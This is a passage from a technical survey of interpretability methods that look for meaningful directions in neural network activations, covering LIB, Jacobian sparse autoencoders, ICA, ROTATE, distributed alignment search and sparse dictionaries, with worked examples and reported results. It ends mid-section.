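LIB finds its directions by factorisation, rather than by minimising a sparsity score as Baker's method does. For a single input, this kind of factorisation gives the sparsest possible interactions, but Bushnaq and colleagues have not proved that it does so for a dataset. LIB can also fail to distinguish between directions of equal importance. If the next layer copies a and b into separate outputs of equal strength, M is a multiple of the identity. LIB could then return the mixtures (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 instead of a and b, although the mixtures make the connections dense.

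### Tests on small models

The researchers compared LIB with PCA by counting the connections a model needs in each basis. They estimated each connection's strength with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight path from zero to the actual activation. They then removed as many weak connections as they could without performance falling below a set level.

The first test used one-layer transformers trained to add two numbers and output the remainder after division by 113. Networks often learn to do this by representing numbers as waves of a few frequencies, so the results can be compared with a known solution. To keep 99.9% accuracy, LIB needed fewer connections than PCA across the attention layer in all five seeds, and across the MLP in three. Between the attention layer and the MLP, the researchers counted 14 PCA directions that seemed to have no effect on later layers,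 compared with 3 for LIB.

LIB directions were not clearly easier to interpret. The researchers counted how many of the ten most important directions in each layer had a single wave that explained over 90% of the variance.

| Basis | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 16 | 13 | 18 | 16 | 5 |
| LIB | 14 | 13 | 18 | 16 | 13 |

LIB's entire advantage comes from seed 4. An algorithm for grouping the directions separated the frequencies fairly well in one hand-picked model, but not reliably in the others.

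LIB did better on CIFAR-10, where it gave sparser connections than PCA at every layer and in all five seeds. In the seed examined most closely, 25 connections between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original model's. The models were fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 60 ReLU neurons, and they classified only 46.6% to 48.4% of test images correctly, against about 41% for a linear classifier on the pixels.

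LIB also isolated one direction per layer that separated animals from vehicles, a distinction PCA spread over several directions. The last layer's direction alone had an AUROC of 0.932, compared with 0.946 for the full model. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random example of one group above a random example of the other. The true label explained only 54% of the variance along the direction, so the researchers replaced each image's value with the average for its true group, which raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%. Some improvement is unsurprising because the replacement gives the network part of the answer, but the result shows that the network uses this direction to tell animals from vehicles.

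PCA was the only baseline in these comparisons, so they don't show whether LIB is better than the neuron basis. This matters most for the CIFAR-10 networks, because their ReLUs already privilege the neuron axes.

### The failure on language models

Bushnaq and colleagues then applied LIB to GPT-2 small and to TinyStories-1M, a language model whose residual stream has 64 coordinates. In GPT-2 small, they could remove 80% to 95% of the connections in either the LIB or the PCA basis before the loss rose by 0.1, which they described as a relatively large increase. LIB allowed slightly more removals than PCA in some early attention layers and most MLP layers, but the results were noisy.

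The first four LIB directions in GPT-2 small tracked a token's position in the text, which explained about 97% of their variance. PCA found almost the same thing. Most other directions were not interpretable. Direction 109 in the sixth block, for example, responded most to the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and to surnames beginning with H, but neither explained its moderate activations. The connections across the attention and MLP layers were too dense to interpret by hand and showed no sign of separate modules.

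LIB consistently outperformed PCA on the attention and MLP layers of TinyStories-1M. The researchers computed LIB from gradients on 50,000 sequences for that model but only 500 for GPT-2 small, so more data might have helped the larger model. They didn't pursue this because even raising the share of removable connections from about 80% to 90% would not have made the model understandable.

Their explanation is that language models have more features than dimensions, which would make LIB's central assumption wrong. In a discussion of the results, a reader suggested that gradients could also miss important connections, because attention weights that are almost exactly 0 or 1 barely respond to small changes. The reply was that evaluating gradients along a whole path from a baseline, which should catch such connections, had given similar results.

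Superposition would explain LIB's failure on language models, but so would a poor choice of rotation. LIB can't separate equally important directions, and a language model probably has many directions of nearly equal importance. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against using LIB on language models, but weaker evidence that no good rotation exists.

### Jacobian sparse autoencoders

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the goal of sparse computation but gave up the limit on the number of directions. They train two sparse autoencoders together, one on the input x of an MLP and one on its output y. As usual, each learns to rebuild its activation vector from a few active latents, in this case the k largest. The addition is a penalty on the Jacobian J of the output latents with respect to the input latents:

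loss = error in rebuilding x + error in rebuilding y + (λ/k²) Σ|Jᵢⱼ|

The penalty has weight λ. The method computes the output latents from the input latents by rebuilding x, running the MLP on it and encoding the result with the second autoencoder. After each training step, it also rescales every direction used for rebuilding to length 1, so that changing the scale of the latents can't by itself lower the penalty.

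With 32,000 latents on each side and 1,000 tokens in a batch, the full Jacobians would have about a trillion entries. But only k latents are active on each side for any token, so at most k² entries per token can be nonzero. With k = 32, that is 1,024 entries, about a millionth of each token's Jacobian. For these MLPs, those entries can be computed exactly with only three matrix multiplications.

Farnik and colleagues tested the method on Pythia language models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The new autoencoders had far fewer large Jacobian entries than ordinary ones. At a moderate penalty, around λ = 0.5 for the largest model, they preserved the model's performance almost as well as ordinary autoencoders, and their latents received about the same automated interpretability ratings. Stronger penalties made the reconstruction worse, almost entirely on the output side.

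To check whether the sparsity reflected something the models had learned, the researchers repeated the analysis on transformers with randomly reset weights. The trained models had much sparser Jacobians, and the penalty produced a larger relative improvement in them. Baker's proposal lacked this kind of control. The control is especially useful here because, in earlier work, ordinary sparse autoencoders received about equally good interpretability ratings on trained and random transformers.

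A Jacobian describes only small changes, so the researchers also tested larger ones. They subtracted 1 from an active input latent, whose typical value was 2.5, and measured the change in an output latent. The Jacobian predicted the size of the change almost exactly for 97.7% of pairs of input and output latents. In one layer of the smallest model, 88% of the relationships between input and output latents were linear, and another 10% were flat up to a threshold and linear beyond it.

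Most of the exceptions are connections that the Jacobian misses. In that layer, 2.1% of pairs, or about 20 of the 1,024 active pairs per token, had a Jacobian entry near zero but a large actual change, usually because the subtraction pushed the output latent below its threshold. The tests also changed one latent while holding the others fixed, so the slope of a relationship could differ between texts.

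The method covers one MLP at a time. The first version also handled only the older MLP design used in GPT-2. Most recent models use MLPs that multiply two sets of hidden units together, and Farnik and colleagues expected the method to be fairly easy to extend to these.

### Sharing directions across a skip connection

Because the autoencoders sit directly on either side of the MLP, the method also leaves out the skip path around it. In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) tried to extend the method to whole blocks in a four-layer transformer with 216,000 parameters. They replaced LayerNorm with a function that acts on each coordinate separately, because LayerNorm makes every output depend on every input and complicates the Jacobian. They then scored pairs of autoencoders by how much the model's predictions changed as they removed the weakest connections between latents.

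Across the MLPs alone, the Jacobian penalty improved the total score by 8.5% over ordinary autoencoders. It raised the score by 24.5% and 9.6% in the two middle layers and lowered it in the first and last. Fillingham and colleagues could not train the method effectively across whole transformer blocks.

In their alternative, the staircase autoencoder, each layer's dictionary contains all the directions from earlier layers plus a set of new ones, with no Jacobian penalty. A feature that passes through a block unchanged can therefore keep the same latent on both sides, much as a shared rotation keeps the skip path sparse. At any given layer, 55% to 75% of the active latents came from earlier layers' sets.

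Staircase autoencoders improved the relative score, which divides by the number of possible connections, by 63% across whole transformer blocks, and they kept an advantage in GPT-2 small. But their dictionaries grow with depth, and Fillingham and colleagues warn that inactive latents can inflate the relative score. On the absolute score across the blocks containing the MLPs, staircase autoencoders did better than ordinary ones in the first layer and worse in the other three.

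## Rotations chosen by statistics or by a stated hypothesis

The Jacobian methods look for axes that make the connections between layers sparse. Some older techniques need only a set of activation vectors or a single weight matrix and choose the axes that maximise a statistic. Researchers can also start with a hypothesis about what a network computes and search for axes along which the hypothesis holds.

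### Variance and amplification

PCA, the first stage of LIB, orders perpendicular axes by the variance of the activations along them. The first axis is the unit vector u that maximizes uᵀCu, where C is the covariance matrix of the activations. The coordinates along these axes are uncorrelated, so knowing one doesn't help predict another with a linear formula.

Singular value decomposition, or SVD, applies a similar rule to a weight matrix M. It splits the matrix into simple parts:

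M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here v₁ is the input direction that M amplifies most, u₁ is the direction of the resulting output, and σ₁ is the amplification factor. Each later pair is defined the same way, but restricted to directions orthogonal to the earlier ones. Multiplying an attention head's value and output matrices gives a matrix that maps the residual stream back to itself, so each v is a direction the head reads and the matching u is a direction it writes.

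Beren Millidge and Sid Black argued in 2022 that the singular vectors of transformer weight matrices are highly interpretable, and researchers are still developing the idea. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to interpret attention heads in CLIP without any input data. In *Beyond Components* (2025), Ahmad, Joshi and Modi decompose attention heads and MLP layers, then mask each direction separately to find those that drive the model's behaviour. Aquin Labs applied a tiled version of SVD to Gemma-2-2B in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD* (2026).

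SVD describes what a matrix would do to any input, including inputs that never occur, so the direction with the greatest amplification may hardly appear in real activations. The directions it returns must also be perpendicular. Suppose a head reads two features whose directions are 60 degrees apart and writes them with equal strength to perpendicular directions. SVD then gives the sum and the difference of the two feature directions as the head's top two reading directions, so each one mixes both features.

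### Why uncorrelated directions can still be mixtures

PCA has the same problem even when the features are perpendicular. Take two independent features, s₁ and s₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The mixtures (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2 also have variance 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so they are as uncorrelated as the features. But if the features are rarely nonzero, the mixtures are usually either both zero or both nonzero, so they are far from independent.

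PCA therefore can't distinguish the features from the mixtures. When the variances differ, it does return a definite answer, but it ranks directions by variance, so a high-variance mixture can come before a low-variance feature. Whitening, which rescales the principal components to variance 1, removes even these differences in variance, so every rotation of the whitened data gives uncorrelated coordinates.

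Independent component analysis, or ICA, chooses among these rotations by the shape of the distributions. A mixture of independent quantities tends to look more like a normal distribution than the quantities do, so ICA looks for the directions whose values look least normal. Kurtosis is one way to measure this. If s₁ and s₂ both have excess kurtosis κ, the direction at angle θ between them has excess kurtosis

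κ(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ)

For positive κ, excess kurtosis is largest at 0 and 90 degrees, where the direction matches one of the features, and smallest at 45 degrees. For example, let each feature be 0 on 99% of inputs and otherwise 10 or −10 with equal probability. Each feature then has variance 1 and excess kurtosis 97, while the 45-degree mixtures have excess kurtosis 48.5, so a search for high kurtosis would recover the features.

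If the features are normally distributed, κ is 0 and every angle scores the same. Like PCA, ICA can't find more directions than the layer has dimensions.

### ICA on language models

ICA has had a poor reputation as a tool for language models. Liu and Han (2026) argue in *ICA Lens* that this is mostly because researchers used standard software that works poorly on language-model activations. They used FastICA, a common algorithm that whitens the activations and then searches for a rotation. Their version scores each direction with the logarithm of the hyperbolic cosine, a standard substitute for kurtosis that is less sensitive to extreme values.

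With a million activation vectors per layer from GPT-2 small, the standard procedure converged on only two of the 12 layers. A few tokens with very long activation vectors distorted the fit, and a handful of directions kept oscillating after the rest had settled. Dividing each activation vector by its length raised the number of usable layers to eight, and accepting a fit once 95% of the directions had settled raised it to ten. If a layer still fails, the method repeats the fit with half as many directions.

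Liu and Han applied the method to GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. They also measured the directions of publicly released sparse autoencoders, which were much less normally distributed than random directions, although the autoencoders weren't trained for this. The ICA directions were even less normally distributed. Many matched a sparse autoencoder direction, but others had no close counterpart.

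Two standard tests then compared ICA with public sparse autoencoders. Sparse probing measures how well a few directions can predict a labelled concept. On this test, ICA was competitive with the sparse autoencoders and consistently better than PCA. Targeted probe perturbation measures whether removing the directions tied to one concept disrupts a classifier for that concept while leaving classifiers for other concepts intact. ICA did better than the sparse autoencoders when this test removed a small or medium number of directions.

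These results are good evidence that the shape of a distribution is a better guide to useful directions than its variance. But Liu and Han found that the least normal directions tend to need the least context to activate, so choosing directions by shape favors those that depend on little context. A direction that responds to a single word is easy to label from its top examples, but one that tracks the argument of a whole paragraph may be just as important to the model and have a less extreme distribution.

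### ROTATE

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) uses kurtosis without activation vectors. Its method, ROTATE, breaks one neuron's weight vector into several directions called vocabulary channels.

In most recent language models, an MLP neuron has three weight vectors. The neuron reads from the residual stream through a gate vector and an input vector, applies a nonlinearity to the gate value, and multiplies the two values to get its activation. It then adds its output vector, scaled by the activation, to the residual stream. All three vectors have the same dimension as the residual stream, so ROTATE can multiply any of them by U, the matrix that turns the stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary. For a weight vector w, the scores are wU.

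The method assumes that a direction representing one concept gives extreme scores to a few related tokens and ordinary scores to the rest, so its scores have high kurtosis across the vocabulary. Avrahamy and colleagues checked this with neurons that earlier researchers had linked to single concepts. The median neuron in this group had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B. In OLMo-2 7B, the kurtosis of neurons' output vectors was near zero before training and rose sharply early in training, so the model learned this property.

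To find a channel v, ROTATE applies a learned Householder matrix to the weights:

v = wR, with R = I − 2hhᵀ/|h|²

Gradient descent adjusts the vector h to minimise

−λ log(1 + excess kurtosis of vU) + 1 − cosine similarity of v and w

The kurtosis term pushes v towards a direction that affects few tokens, and the last two terms keep v close to the original weights. The constant λ sets the balance between these two effects.

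Each run finds one channel, and repeated runs mostly find the same one. After each run, ROTATE therefore masks the tokens whose scores lie more than a set number of standard deviations from the mean, which excludes them from the kurtosis, and searches again. It does this 50 times for each weight vector. It also masks "glitch tokens" from the start, because these barely trained tokens have extreme embeddings that would otherwise skew the search. In a test with 20 repeats, the channels accounted for 78% of the length of the original weight vector with masking and 19% without it.

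Despite the method's name, a Householder matrix is a reflection. It flips the component along h and leaves everything perpendicular to h unchanged. Composing two of them gives a rotation, but this made almost no difference to the results because a single reflection can already reach every candidate. For any v of the same length as w, choosing h = w − v gives a reflection that sends w to v. R is therefore only a convenient way to search over directions.

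The channels also don't form a rotated basis. Each comes from a different matrix, and 50 channels are far fewer than the stream's thousands of dimensions. The channels aren't perpendicular either. In the best setting that Avrahamy and colleagues tried, the absolute cosine similarity between two channels of the same neuron averaged 0.22, whereas for random directions in Gemma's stream it would be below 0.02. In this respect, ROTATE is closer to a small dictionary for each neuron than to PCA or ICA.

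### How well the channels describe neurons

Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two layers of Gemma-2-2B-it. A language model described each gate channel based on the channel's top tokens and the texts that activated it most, then wrote 40 examples that fit the description and 40 that didn't. The channel passed their narrow test of "faithfulness" if the neuron responded significantly more strongly to the matching examples.

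For completeness, they took inputs that strongly activated a neuron and found the channel that best aligned with each input. A language model then had to pick that channel's description from five options, so random guessing would score 0.20.

No sparse autoencoders existed for decomposing a neuron's weights, so the baselines used existing ones trained on the residual stream. For each neuron, both baselines used the 15 learned directions with the largest dot products with its weights. One used existing descriptions of these directions, and the other used new descriptions generated by the same procedure as for ROTATE. ROTATE's faithfulness ranged from 0.46 to 0.71, compared with 0.33 to 0.49 for the two baselines. The table shows the better baseline in each case.

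| Model and layer | Faithfulness, ROTATE | Faithfulness, sparse autoencoder | Completeness, ROTATE | Completeness, sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Llama, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Gemma, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

ROTATE's advantage is consistent, but over half of the channels in Gemma failed the faithfulness test. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because the autoencoders were trained to reconstruct activation vectors, not to explain neurons, and because ROTATE could match each input to one of 50 channels instead of 15, which may have raised its completeness score.

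The researchers chose these layers because the residual stream there aligns well with the vocabulary. In the other layers they tried, the method scored lower on completeness, at 0.36 to 0.44. Faithfulness in Gemma hardly changed with depth. ROTATE also can't find functions that have little to do with particular tokens, such as tracking position or regulating the model's confidence.

In the same tests on 40 Gemma neurons, FastICA scored 0.25 for faithfulness and 0.18 for completeness, both about chance. This doesn't contradict Liu and Han's result, because the tasks differ. Liu and Han ran ICA on a million activation vectors, while Avrahamy and colleagues used it to decompose individual neurons, running it on the embeddings of the tokens most and least similar to a neuron's weights.

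For example, one neuron in layer 18 of Gemma has a positive activation on text about negation and polarity, including code with minus signs, and a negative activation on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817". ROTATE found a gate channel for "negative" and another for "until". It also found output channels that promote "negative" and "positive" when the activation is positive, and "until" and "wait" when it is negative.

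Ablation supports the view that the channels are separate. Removing a gate channel drove the neuron's activation towards zero on the inputs assigned to that channel and left it almost unchanged on other inputs. Part of this effect follows from the method, which assigned each input to the channel it aligned with most.

For 20 Gemma neurons, 97% of the channels' top tokens were outside the top 200 of the neuron's own scores. Avrahamy and colleagues take this as evidence that ROTATE reveals tokens a direct reading would miss. But the median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, close to what randomly chosen tokens would give, so the search may be adding some of the structure attributed to the neuron. However, the faithfulness scores show that many channels do predict the neuron's behaviour, and four runs from different starting points found similar channels. Running the same search on random weight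 vectors would help show how much of the structure comes from the neuron.

### Choosing the axes with labels

Labelled examples can also fix the rotation that whitening leaves open. In 2020, Zhi Chen, Yijie Bei and Cynthia Rudin introduced concept whitening, which replaces a normalisation layer in an image classifier with one that whitens the activations and then rotates them. Training alternates between the classification task and adjusting the rotation so that images of each chosen concept, such as beds or airplanes, have high values along that concept's axis. The resulting networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones. Because this method changes the network to create interpretable axes, it can't show which axes an ordinary network uses.

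### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) leaves the network unchanged and tests a hypothesis about how it works. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) start with a simple algorithm that could solve the network's task and choose one of the algorithm's intermediate variables. They look for a rotation R of a layer's activations that places this variable in a few coordinates.

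The test uses two inputs, called the base and the source. The researchers run the network on both, rotate the two activation vectors, and copy the chosen coordinates from the source into the base:

h′ = Rᵀ(P R h_source + (I − P) R h_base)

P is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each copied coordinate and a 0 for each of the others. The network then continues from h′. If the copied coordinates hold the variable, the network's output should match the algorithm's output after the same swap. Gradient descent adjusts R to make the outputs match over many pairs of inputs, while the network's weights stay fixed. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the two outputs match.

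Geiger and colleagues illustrate the idea with a network that computes "p and q". It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and has two hidden units:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. The hypothesis is that the hidden layer stores p and q separately. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, changing p from 0 to 1 in the base should change the output from false to true.

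The hidden layer is a 20-degree rotation of the inputs, so the base input (0, 1) has hidden values (−0.34, 0.94) and the source input (1, 1) has (0.60, 1.28). Copying h₁ from the source to the base in the original axes gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, so the answer is still false and the hypothesis seems wrong. Reversing the rotation before copying the first coordinate gives (1, 1), which rotates back to (0.60, 1.28). The sum is now 1.88, so the answer becomes true, as predicted.

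### What DAS found in small networks and in BERT

In the first experiment, small ReLU networks received two pairs of objects and had to decide whether the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. The hypothesis was that the networks check each pair for equality and then compare the results. In the first layer, DAS found rotations that gave 100% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best match found between the hypothesis's variables and groups of neurons. By the third layer, DAS did no better than chance.

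The second test used a version of the language model BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences in each pair differed in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS again reached 100% for a variable recording whether one word entails the other. But a second rotation could split the same coordinates into the identities of the two words, with up to 98% accuracy. BERT was apparently storing the words themselves, despite the perfect score for the entailment variable. In the equality networks, accuracy on the same check stayed near chance, which suggests that those networks had computed an abstract relation.

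Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on random, untrained networks. It did not raise accuracy in small networks, but when the hidden layer was much larger than the input, it could do so by exploiting random structure. A high score in a wide layer therefore needs other supporting evidence.

### A language model with 7 billion parameters

DAS requires researchers to choose how many coordinates each variable gets. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) removed this step by learning the number along with the rotation. It applied the new version to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter instruction-following model, where each rotation was a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. The researchers told Alpaca to say yes only if an amount lay between two prices, and it answered correctly 85% of the time.

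They compared four algorithms, all of which solve the task perfectly. The algorithm that checks the amount against the lower limit reached an accuracy of 0.90, and the one that checks it against both limits reached 0.86. The algorithm based on the midpoint of the range reached only 0.70, and the one that treats the range as a single variable only 0.72, although random rotations gave these two a higher baseline (about 0.60, compared with 0.50 for the first two). In successful cases, each variable needed 5% to 10% of the dimensions.

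The strongest evidence comes from reusing the rotations. Wu and colleagues learned one rotation on a single price range, and it scored 0.95 on another range. Others scored 0.83 when the researchers added irrelevant text or had the model answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". DAS also found alignments that scored up to 69% in a randomly initialised model of the same size, so a high score alone could have been an accident, but those scores fell to zero in the transfer tests.

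DAS can compare only algorithms that someone has proposed. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classifies it as a "what-then-where" method, meaning one that fixes an algorithm and then looks for it in the activations. The paper questions whether such explanations are unique, and in the BERT result they were not.

### The illusion objection

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a swap can change the output as predicted even when the network doesn't use the swapped direction. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

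h = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃

The third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero. For an input of 1, h = (1, 0, 1). Replacing its component along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the component from an input of 5 gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The swap does this without changing the third unit. It uses the difference between the inputs in the first unit to change the second, which changes the output.

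No input to this network could produce the vector (3, 2, 1). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) deals with the more general problem of interventions that push a network into states it doesn't normally reach.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on sentences that mention Mary and John and then break off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", where the next word should be "Mary". DAS found a direction among the neurons of one MLP that seemed to hold the order of the names. Swapping along this direction cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but swapping the MLP's entire activation vector made the preference slightly stronger. The researchers then removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero, which should make no difference if the model uses the direction. Swapping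 along what remained cut the preference by only 13.5%.

A direction that DAS found in the residual stream passed the same check. It reduced the preference by 140.7% on average, which reversed it, and by 127.5% after the researchers removed the ignored part. They consider the residual stream less prone to the illusion than MLP neurons. In GPT-2 small, 3,072 neurons write to a stream of 768 dimensions, so the output matrix ignores at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activation space. The Alpaca experiments searched the residual stream, so this objection applies less strongly to them.

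In a 2024 reply, several of the researchers behind DAS argued that even intuitive and desirable explanations count as illusions under this definition, and that the cases found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The toy network partly supports them. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating its hidden layer makes the "illusory" direction the one that carries the signal, so the distinction there depends on the choice of axes. They answer that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model. I find that answer convincing for the MLP result, because swapping the whole MLP had no comparable effect. The result doesn't discredit DAS in general, and the check Makelov and colleagues propose is easy to add.

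### Why the map has to be simple

DAS assumes that a rotation can separate the variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if any reversible map can replace R, then under fairly mild assumptions some map can align any algorithm for a task with any network that solves it.

The proof relies on two properties. First, each input has its own activation vector, so a sufficiently flexible map can identify the input and set the chosen coordinates to whatever values the algorithm requires. Second, every output is reachable from the layer, so after a swap the map can return an activation vector that produces the required answer. The map therefore carries out the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network.

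Sutter and colleagues also found this in practice, using a task like the one with Mary and John and Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. With a nonlinear map, they reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised models, which can't do the task. On the largest model, a rotation came close to perfect accuracy only after full training, and its accuracy rose roughly as the model improved at the task.

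Restricting the map to a rotation makes a successful alignment much more informative, but it makes failures harder to interpret. In the equality task, rotations stopped working in the third layer, while nonlinear maps still gave nearly perfect accuracy. The network may store the variables nonlinearly in that layer, or the nonlinear map may have computed them itself. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be.

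## Sparse dictionaries with more directions than dimensions

A rotation has only as many axes as the layer has dimensions, and DAS also needs someone to propose an algorithm first. A sparse autoencoder avoids both restrictions because it learns more directions than the layer has dimensions, using only unlabeled activation vectors.

### Encoding and decoding one vector

An encoder turns the activation vector h into a much longer list z, with one number per latent, and a decoder turns z back into an approximation h′. The usual form, as in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is

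z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

h′ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary. The matching row of W_enc determines how active that latent is, and the two b vectors are learned offsets. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

|h − h′|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction loss and the second is the sparsity penalty. Without the penalty, a dictionary twice as long as the vector could reconstruct it perfectly by giving each neuron one latent for positive values and one for negative values, which would explain nothing. As in Jacobian sparse autoencoders, the directions also have length 1, so rescaling can't lower the penalty.

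For a small example, take the three directions at 120 degrees again: (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). Suppose the decoder has learned them and the offsets are zero. If the first two features are active with strengths 1 and 0.4, h is (0.80, 0.35). Dot products with the three directions would lose the second feature, but the encoder can learn different weights, such as (1, 0.58), (0, 1.15) and (0, −1.15). Its readings are then 1.0, 0.4 and −0.4, and the ReLU turns the last one into 0. The decoder computes

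1.0 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (−0.5, 0.87) = (0.80, 0.35)

The reconstruction is exact, so with λ = 0.1 the whole loss is the penalty, 0.14.

The same encoder does worse when the first and third features have strengths 1 and 0.4. Here h is (0.80, −0.35), the latents are 0.6, 0 and 0.4, and the decoder returns (0.40, −0.35). The loss rises to 0.26. Other weights for the first latent could handle these two vectors, but none work for every pair of strengths, because the correct value is h₁ + 0.58|h₂|, which a single ReLU unit can't compute. An autoencoder can therefore have the right dictionary and still compute the wrong feature strengths.

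The penalty also makes active latents slightly too weak. If one feature is active with strength 1 and its latent has value z, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.1, the latent settles at 0.95 instead of 1. TopK autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest latents for each vector. BatchTopK keeps the Bk largest across a batch of B vectors, so complicated inputs can use more latents than simple ones. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares BatchTopK with the penalised version on vectors that describe the Earth's surface. A third option, JumpReLU, sets every value below a learned threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged.

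Some latents stop firing during training and then get almost no training signal. Shi and colleagues describe a remedy that trains these dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones missed. They also warn against assuming that a latent is one of the model's features, and cite a variant that improved reconstruction without making the latents more interpretable in a blinded human evaluation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that reconstruction alone can't reliably separate two features that always occur together, because other pairs of directions in the same plane may fit the data equally well.

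### Transcoders and the residual stream

An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network but not the computation that produced them. A transcoder has the same parts and a different target. It reads the input x of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output y:

y′ = W_dec ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

Training minimises |y − y′|² plus a sparsity penalty, which produces a wider, sparser substitute for the MLP. Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda used such substitutes in 2024 to trace circuits in language models.

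The residual stream makes this attractive because everything written to it is added up. Suppose latent i of one transcoder has activation zᵢ and writes along dᵢ, and latent j of a later transcoder reads with encoder weights eⱼ. The skip connections carry the first latent's output forward unchanged, so it contributes

zᵢ(eⱼ · dᵢ)

to the second latent before the ReLU. The factor eⱼ · dᵢ is a property of the weights and is the same for every input. Layer normalisation rescales the contribution, and routes through attention need separate treatment, but this is still much simpler than the situation with autoencoders on either side of an MLP. There, the connection between two latents runs through the MLP's own nonlinearity, which is why Farnik and colleagues had to compute Jacobians.

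The stream also creates a redundancy. Several MLPs in a row may strengthen the same feature, and a separate transcoder for each would have to learn it again every time. In 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the cross-layer transcoder to deal with this. Each latent reads the stream at one layer but has its own decoder direction for that layer's MLP and for every later one, so the predicted output of the MLP at layer L is a sum over all layers up to L:

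y′(L) = W_dec(1→L)z(1) + … + W_dec(L→L)z(L)

One latent can then represent a feature that the original network builds up over ten layers. This shortens explanations, but it may also merge several real steps into one. In an 18-layer test model, replacing every MLP with the largest cross-layer transcoder preserved the most likely next token only about half the time. To explain a particular output, Ameisen and colleagues add correction terms for whatever the latents miss on that prompt.

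### From a one-layer model to GPT-4

Dictionary learning is decades old, but its use on language models grew quickly in 2023. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. The latents included ones for Arabic script, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of encoding data as text), and people rated the latents as much more interpretable than the neurons. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues reported similar findings on small language models the same year.

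In 2024 Anthropic extended the method to a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with up to 34 million latents. One latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, and forcing that latent to a high value made Claude claim to be the bridge. OpenAI trained a TopK autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4. When the autoencoder's reconstructions replaced GPT-4's original activations, performance fell to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute.

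The method scales, and many individual latents are striking. Most of the debate since then has been about whether the latents are the right units and whether they are useful for anything a simpler method can't do.

### Latents that split

In the 2023 experiments, the latents found depended on the size of the dictionary. A dictionary with 512 latents had one for base64, while a dictionary with 4,096 had three, including one that fired mostly on digits. If a larger dictionary always yields finer categories, no particular size is obviously correct.

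Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues described a more troublesome version in *A Is for Absorption*. A latent may seem to detect words that begin with S but not activate on "short", because a separate latent for "short" already includes the S direction. Someone who read only the first latent's description would not expect the exception.

The sparsity penalty favors merging features that occur together into one latent. If "begins with S" and "the word short" have perpendicular directions p and a, both with strength 1, representing them with two separate latents incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single latent along (p + a)/√2 reconstructs the same vector with an activation of 1.41, so its penalty is 1.41λ. In a TopK autoencoder, merging them frees one of the k active latents to represent another feature. Adding latents to the dictionary doesn't remove this advantage.

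### Different seeds, different latents

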